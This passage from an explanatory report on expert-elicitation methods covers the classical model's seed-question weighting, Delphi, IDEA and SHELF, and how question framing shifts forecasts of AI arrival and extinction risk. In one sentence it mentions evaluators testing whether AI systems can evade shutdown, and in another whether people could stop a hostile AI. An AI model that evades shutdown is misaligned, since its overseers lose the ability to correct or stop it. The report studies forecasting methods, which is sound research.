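All 49 studies used the fixed-probability format, asking experts for quantiles. People in the laboratory experiments gave ranges that were much too narrow in this format, but some did worse than others. The classical model uses seed questions to identify the experts who cope with the format best, and gives them more weight. It should therefore reduce a format's effect to the extent that the effect varies between people.

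Barons and Aspinall studied an unprecedented event, Brexit, in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019). In July 2018, they asked ten specialists how much food prices would rise by June 2020 if Britain left the European Union with or without a deal. They asked for "lowest plausible", best and "highest plausible" figures, and told the experts that they would treat these as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. But one person's idea of "plausible" may cover 60% of the possibilities and another's 95%. The seed questions used the same wording to ask about past changes in food prices, so experts whose ranges were too narrow would miss more of the true values and receive less weight.

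The no-deal forecast was a median rise of 22.5%, with a 90% range from 1% to 52%. Britain kept its existing trade terms until the end of 2020, so nobody can check that forecast. The seed questions tested how well the experts could express uncertainty about ordinary price changes, but not whether they understood how customs checks would affect food supplies.

The benefit also depends on using the same format for the test questions and the questions of interest. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) recommend that analysts give industry experts fixed intervals and ask for the probability of each one where possible, since experts may not be used to quantiles. An organiser who used intervals for the questions of interest but quantiles for the test questions would be weighting experts by their skill at a different task.

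Weighting only combines the answers that experts gave and does not adjust them. Colson and Cooke therefore prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration", because engineers tend to assume that calibrating experts means adjusting their answers, as one would adjust an instrument. Three equally informative experts with calibration scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of 57%, 29% and 14% if all of them are above the cutoff. Under the same conditions, experts with scores of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001 get the same weights, although their answers are far less trustworthy. In the political violence study, all 15 experts whom Calleo scored were below 0.001, and the standard method gave one of them 98% of the weight.

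For this reason, weighting does not remove a shift that all the experts share, and neither do the rules that treat experts equally. If a question format makes everyone's dates too early, the weights could offset part of the shift only if the experts with the latest dates happened to score higher on the seed questions.

Experts do seem to share many of their errors. For each expert and seed in the 2019 ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke recorded where the true value fell on the expert's distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Differences between the seeds accounted for 55% of the variation, and differences between the experts for less than 2%. For two of the 16 seeds, the true value was on average at the 94th percentile, so nearly the whole panel had guessed too low. This measure understates how much experts differ, because someone whose ranges are too narrow on both sides will still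 average about 0.5. But when one expert was surprised, most of the others were surprised in the same direction, and choosing between experts gains little in such cases.

Calleo explains why it is unsafe for the organisers to estimate a shared shift from the seeds and remove it, for example by raising every forecast because the true values came out above most experts' medians on nearly all seeds. Every expert faces the same true values, so a panel that leans low looks exactly like a well-calibrated panel whose seeds all happened to come out high. Even if the lean is real, it may come from the experts' beliefs about the subject and not from the question format.

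Randomising the format of the seed questions would separate framing effects from bad luck with the seeds. Half the panel would give quantiles for each seed, and the other half would give the probability that the true value is below a stated figure, which the organisers would have to pick without looking at the answers. Bad luck would affect both halves equally, so a consistent gap between them would be a framing effect, and the known answers would show which format came closer. This would repeat the laboratory experiments on populations and distances with a panel of experts. The 49 studies used only quantiles, so they could not make this comparison, and no other study seems to have varied the framing of seeds for a panel of experts.

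### From seeds to events without precedent

Cross-validation tests whether experts who do well on some seeds also do well on others. Organisers can rarely check whether they do well on the questions of interest, because those questions usually concern things that nobody can measure. Cooke and colleagues note that if the differences between experts come from something peculiar to the seeds, the results may not extend to those questions.

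Experts' answers to test questions are the best guide to their judgement when the test questions resemble the target questions. Someone who gives good ranges for the ice that Greenland lost in recent years probably has a better idea than most of how much it will lose in the next decade. Those ranges are a weaker guide to how well the same person can judge the chance of a sudden collapse, which may depend on processes that haven't begun. A survey about human extinction through AI could include test questions on next year's benchmark scores, chip sales or company revenues. Good answers would show that a person follows the field and knows the limits of that knowledge, but they would be little evidence that the person can judge whether people could stop a hostile AI system.

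The best evidence on this comes from the XPT, where accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. If that holds for seeds too, weights based on them would on average leave the estimate of extinction risk unchanged but make it much noisier. Suppose experts' answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, as the AI researchers' answers about HLMI roughly did. Averaging 80 experts leaves a typical chance error of about 0.2 in log-odds, or 25% in odds. In Calleo's simulations, weighting with a cutoff was equivalent to averaging about 1.4 experts, which would raise the chance error to about 1.7, or a factor of more than five in odds.

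The method also doesn't fit these questions well, because it needs quantities with quantiles, and the extinction of humanity by 2100 either happens or doesn't. Organisers could ask for the date of an event instead, but experts who doubt that it will ever happen may have no 95% quantile. Asking for dates would also put the whole survey in the format that gave the earlier dates for HLMI. With ten seeds, only half a true value on average should fall in each of a well-calibrated expert's outer bins, so the seeds barely test a 5% quantile and can't test a forecast of 1 in 10,000.

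Nobody seems to have used the classical model to estimate the risk from AI. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke list cover subjects such as invasive carp in Lake Erie, haemophilia, tobacco and ice sheets.

Supporters of the model can fairly reply that equal weighting also makes an assumption, that the experts are equally good, and the shuffling test has shown that they usually aren't. If a panel includes people who can't express uncertainty at all, seed questions are an easy way to find them. A low cutoff would reduce these people's influence without letting one or two others determine the forecast. Organisers who also publish the equally weighted result and the experts' scores let readers see how much the forecast depends on the weights.

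## Group methods: Delphi and its successors

Group methods let experts see one another's answers, and sometimes the reasons behind them, and then answer again, whereas pooling rules and performance weights leave each expert's answers unchanged. Someone who misread the question or forgot a piece of evidence can fix the mistake before the organisers combine the answers. But experts may also drift towards their colleagues' answers without learning anything, which makes the panel look more certain than it should.

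### Seven experts and the atomic bomb

The best-known group method, Delphi, began at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer sent questionnaires to seven experts: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The experts had to think like a Soviet planner choosing industrial targets in the United States. As Skulmoski (2007) recounts, they estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The work was secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

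heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that the experts' answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round and from 167 to 360 at the end. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Nobody could check the final range against the truth, so the study showed only that the experts moved closer to agreement.

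In the usual form of the method, experts answer the first questionnaire alone and anonymously. According to Dalkey's *Delphi*, typical opening questions ask either for the date of some technical advance or for its probability by a given date. Delphi organisers have therefore long had to choose between the two question formats that gave HLMI forecasts 17 years apart. After the first round, the organisers send everyone the median and the quartiles, the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers, and invite revisions. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) has four questionnaires, and anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half must defend or reconsider it. The others read these defences and may reply. The median of the last round is the group's forecast.

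Practitioners disagree about when to stop the rounds. Dalkey did not push for unanimity, whereas in OTexts' textbook account, *The Delphi method*, the organisers repeat the cycle until they are satisfied with the level of consensus. If organisers stop only when the experts agree, the final agreement is not evidence that the experts are right, because every completed exercise ends that way.

### Agreement and accuracy

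RAND tested the method in 1968 on questions with known answers, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The participants were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Dalkey (1969) reports in *The Delphi Method* that seeing the median and quartiles brought the group's median closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved it further away on 51 and left it unchanged on 80. So when the median moved, it improved 64% of the time.

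In the first round, questions with a wide spread of answers also had large errors, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the errors did. A panel that agrees after two rounds is therefore less trustworthy than one that agreed equally closely from the start.

Dalkey explained the improvement by noting that participants who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose five people average 100 and keep their answers, while five others average 200 and move to the group average of 150. The group average then falls to 125. The group's error shrinks from 60 to 35 if the truth is 90, but grows from 60 to 85 if the truth is 210.

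In a Delphi exercise, people who know roughly how many telephones Africa has are less likely to change their estimates after seeing the group's responses, so the revisions usually make the group more accurate. For an event with no precedent, nobody has comparable knowledge, and the people who hold firm may just be stubborn or committed to a theory. Dalkey's result therefore gives little reason to expect revision to improve estimates for such events.

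Groups in these experiments were also no more accurate when the organisers passed on written reasons from participants with unusual answers. Face-to-face discussion did no better than questionnaires. In one comparison, the questionnaire group was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group on seven, although this could be chance. In another, 23 people went through one round of feedback and then talked in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four, while the conversations improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

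*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), another RAND study, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with properly designed questionnaires. The evidence has since become more favourable. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi did better than simple pooling of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures.

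These counts show how often Delphi won but not by how much, and Dalkey's gains were small. Rowe and Wright warn that the laboratory versions differed from the original in the participants' expertise and the feedback they received. They suspect a well-run Delphi with real experts would do better. This is plausible but hard to test on the questions experts care about.

### When the rounds entrench a framing effect

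Suppose the wording of a question shifts everyone's answers, and the organisers then show everyone the median. Let xᵢ be person i's answer and m the median, and suppose each person moves a fraction c of the way towards it. The new answer is

xᵢ + c(m − xᵢ).

If each expert on a Delphi panel moves a fraction c of the way toward the group median, where c is less than 1, the estimates stay in the same order. The median therefore doesn't change, and it keeps any shift caused by the framing. The gap between any two estimates shrinks by the fraction c, so the panel ends up with the same framing error and a narrower range of estimates.

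An invented example shows how this can mislead. One panel answers fixed-probability questions about when a technology will arrive, and the middle half of its 50% dates runs from 10 to 40 years away, with a median of 20. Another panel answers fixed-year questions, and the middle half of its 50% dates runs from 20 to 80 years away, with a median of 40. Because the ranges overlap, a reader might conclude that the panels roughly agree. If everyone then moves halfway towards their own panel's median, the ranges become 15 to 30 and 30 to 60 years. The panels now appear to disagree sharply, although no one has learned anything about the technology.

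Organisers can carry a framing from one study to the next in the same way. In the 2026 study of economists' forecasts about AI, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would most often choose each of three scenarios. Before answering, they read preliminary averages from LEAP, whose experts had expected 29.8% of a panel to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. Those averages came from the question that some LEAP panellists had misread. The economists thought slow progress more likely than LEAP's experts had, so they didn't just copy the figures, but nobody can tell what they would have answered without seeing them.

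A panel doesn't always converge. The Delphi study of large biological attacks, for example, produced answers across almost the whole scale.

### Talking about what the question means

When a questionnaire gives experts only the group medians as feedback, an expert who misread a question can see that their answer is unusual but not why, so the misreading is rarely discovered. Newer methods therefore include discussion.

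The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Australia developed for conservation and biosecurity, is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first investigates the question alone, gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and then states how confident they are that the range contains the truth. This order makes the expert judge the probability of a stated range, a task on which people in the laboratory studies were much less overconfident. A facilitator then shows the answers side by side without names and leads a discussion of the evidence and the meaning of the question. Misreadings usually emerge here, when someone explains an unusual answer. The experts do not have to agree. They answer again in private, so anyone who misread the question can correct their answer without embarrassment, and the organisers pool these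 second answers.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, goes further and asks the group for one shared probability distribution.

| Step | What happens | How a misreading can surface |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Experts practise on a toy problem | Someone turns out not to understand quartiles |
| Sharing evidence | Experts describe their knowledge, their sources and any interest in the result | Two people turn out to be thinking of different data |
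| Private judgements | Each expert gives a minimum and maximum, then a median and quartiles | An expert asks the facilitator what a term means |
| Discussion | Experts see all the individual curves and explain the differences | An odd curve needs an explanation |
| Group judgement | Experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion | People notice that they are still answering different questions |
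| Feedback | The facilitator states what the agreed curve implies | The implications look wrong to the people who drew it |

Imagining an impartial observer lets people agree on a curve without giving up their own opinions. But the curve is harder to interpret, because it is the group's forecast of what someone else would believe, much as a LEAP panellist's answer was partly a forecast of other panellists' views.

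### SHELF against the classical model

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* tested the methods on the same experts in 2019. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions alone and later answered them again as a group under SHELF. For each question, the analysts calculated the classical model's weights from the other nine, then scored every method against the known answer.

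| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical model gave the most accurate medians, and SHELF gave the best distributions on the other two measures. With three experts and ten questions, the differences could easily be luck. The comparison also favoured SHELF because the group's members had already thought about the questions and now had a facilitator in the room to explain them. SHELF's distributions were also the narrowest, which is good if the discussion pooled real knowledge, but discussion can also make people overconfident.

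Six of the study's seed questions asked for a percentage and four for a number of people per 100,000. One expert gave very different answers from the others on those four, and the classical model gave that expert no weight. Without the four questions, the same expert would have received 45% of the weight, more than either colleague. The scale used in a few questions may therefore have determined how much each expert's opinion counted. The two sets of questions also covered different topics, so the scale may not be the cause, but the expert's answers moved closer to the others' after the group talked.

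Discussion also led the experts to reconsider the time period that two of the seed questions covered. All three had overestimated the answers to both, and after the discussion the group's estimates moved closer to the true values. These problems could not be addressed until the meeting because the experts had completed the private stage at home, without the facilitator that SHELF normally provides.

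### Months of argument about AI

Discussing what a question means is easier than settling a disagreement about the world. In the XPT, participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, the teams read a summary of another team's arguments. By the end, the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI had barely narrowed, and the superforecasters' median on engineered pathogens had moved away from the experts'.

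The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive version in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried group. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

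The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused their changes. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth. The worried group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times the sceptics' at the end.

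Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Participants looked for questions that would test their disagreement, and one of the best was whether evaluators would detect dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The groups agreed much more on some of the other questions.

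| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI surpasses humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Severe harm" includes large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so the first two rows describe different events and the answers are consistent. But a survey that asked only about the next 1,000 years would have shown near agreement between people whose answers about this century differed by a factor of more than 150.

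The percentage scale may also hide some agreement. Many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, and 0.12% is about 1 in 830, which few people would accept as the chance of dying on a flight. The project could usefully have asked everyone to answer again in odds, since these participants had 80 or 31 hours to think and the choice of scale had changed the public's answers by a factor of several hundred thousand.

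Both groups also said they would treat their peers' changes of mind as strong evidence. This is another form of deferring to the group, like moving toward the median, and it helps only if someone first changes their mind for a good reason.

### Showing an expert both formats

Discussion can remove a framing effect if it shows the experts that they are subject to it. If they have all read the same wording, they have no reason to suspect that it influenced them. Having each expert answer in two formats lets them see any conflict between their answers.

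Suppose a researcher is asked in how many years HLMI will have a 50% chance of existing, and she answers 20. Later, asked for the probability that it will exist within 20 years, she answers 30%. A facilitator can show her both answers and ask which one she would bet on. She may realise that she said 30% because she couldn't picture the last few steps, or that she said 20 years because it was a round number. Either way, she has to look for a reason, which neither question alone made her do.

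SHELF guidance recommends collecting the group's judgement in a different form from the experts' private judgements, for example by asking for probabilities after the experts have given quartiles. The motor neurone study did not switch formats because the experts would have needed more training. The AI researchers' survey gave each person only one format, so nobody had conflicting answers from different formats to reconcile.

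People may reconcile their two answers mechanically, by keeping the first and editing the second to match. Organisers could check this by randomising which format comes first. If panellists who start with the fixed-probability format end with a median 50% date 21 years away, and those who start with the fixed-year format end at 39 years, they have only made their second answers match their first. If the two groups end at 28 and 31 years, most of the framing effect has gone. Someone who believes in a wide range may still find no reason to prefer either answer, and organisers should then record the range instead of forcing a choice.

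### Sending inconsistent answers back

Organisers can also look for contradictions without a meeting. The 2026 study of economists' AI forecasts did this on a large scale. Its respondents forecast economic growth and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The three scenarios covered all possibilities, so a consistent overall forecast had to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts.

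The organisers emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers broke this rule or looked odd in one of six other ways, and pointed out those answers. They told people to change only mistakes and offered $50 to those who spent a lot of time on the review. They didn't contact the public. Afterwards, they dropped a person's forecasts for an outcome if the overall answer still lay outside the scenario range. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly US growth under rapid AI progress, before and after the whole procedure.

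| Group | Respondents | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69, then 64 | 3.5%, then 3.3% | 3.5% both times |
| AI experts | 52, then 47 | 4.0%, then 3.7% | 5.4%, then 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38, then 35 | 3.9%, then 3.7% | 4.5%, then 4.0% |
| Public | 401, then 261 | 3.8%, then 3.5% | 5.0%, then 4.5% |

The forecasts without a scenario hardly moved, and the economists' forecasts stayed at 2.5% for both years. Forecasts of the share of people in the labour force also changed by at most about one percentage point. So the checks cleaned the data without changing the conclusions. The public group lost about a third of its respondents, while the other groups lost less than a tenth. The emails may have saved many of the professionals' answers, or the professionals may have made fewer mistakes.

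The checks were also lenient. Someone who gives the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and growth of 2%, 3% and 12%, should forecast 0.3 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.4% overall. An answer of 2.5% passes the range rule because it lies between 2% and 12%. The study also compared overall forecasts with this weighted average, but flagged them only if the difference was more than five times the forecast itself, which here is 12.5 percentage points.

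One of the other checks flagged anyone who expected AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of respondents. Disagreeing with the majority isn't incoherent. An email about it puts the same pressure on a dissenter as the median does in Delphi, though the organisers did say that people could keep such answers.

Even strict checks would have missed most framing effects, because they compare a person's answers with each other. If a format makes all of someone's dates too early by the same proportion, the dates remain coherent. A contradiction appears only when the same person also answers in another format.

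### Crossing discussion with format

In a 1968 Delphi experiment at RAND, Dalkey had one group give a single estimate for each of 20 questions while another gave quartiles. Both groups then saw feedback and answered again. In the first round, the quartile group was closer to the truth on ten questions and the single-estimate group on eight. In the second, the quartile group was closer on 12 and the single-estimate group on eight. Feedback improved 14 of the quartile group's answers and worsened five, while it improved seven of the single-estimate group's answers and worsened one.

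None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups received different feedback. The quartile group saw averages instead of medians, and because its members mostly guessed too low, the averages happened to be closer to the truth. In a later experiment, 30 people gave quartiles and saw medians. Their group answer improved on ten questions and got worse on one, but the experiment had no comparison group.

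When Dalkey turned each person's quartiles into a rough distribution and added the distributions together, the result was about three times as spread out as the single estimates. People had far more doubt than their single estimates suggested, and a Delphi exercise that collects only single numbers would narrow a range that was already too narrow.

Participants in both of Dalkey's formats estimated values, and the questions had known answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether discussion would shrink the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability forecasts of an unprecedented event. Participants in the XPT had months of discussion but weren't randomised to different formats, while the survey of AI researchers randomised formats without any discussion. To combine the two designs, organisers could randomly assign half of a panel to each format, then place some people from each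 half in mixed-format discussion groups and the rest in single-format groups. If the gap between the two formats' forecasts ends up smaller among people in mixed groups than among those in single-format groups, discussion across formats has removed part of the framing effect.
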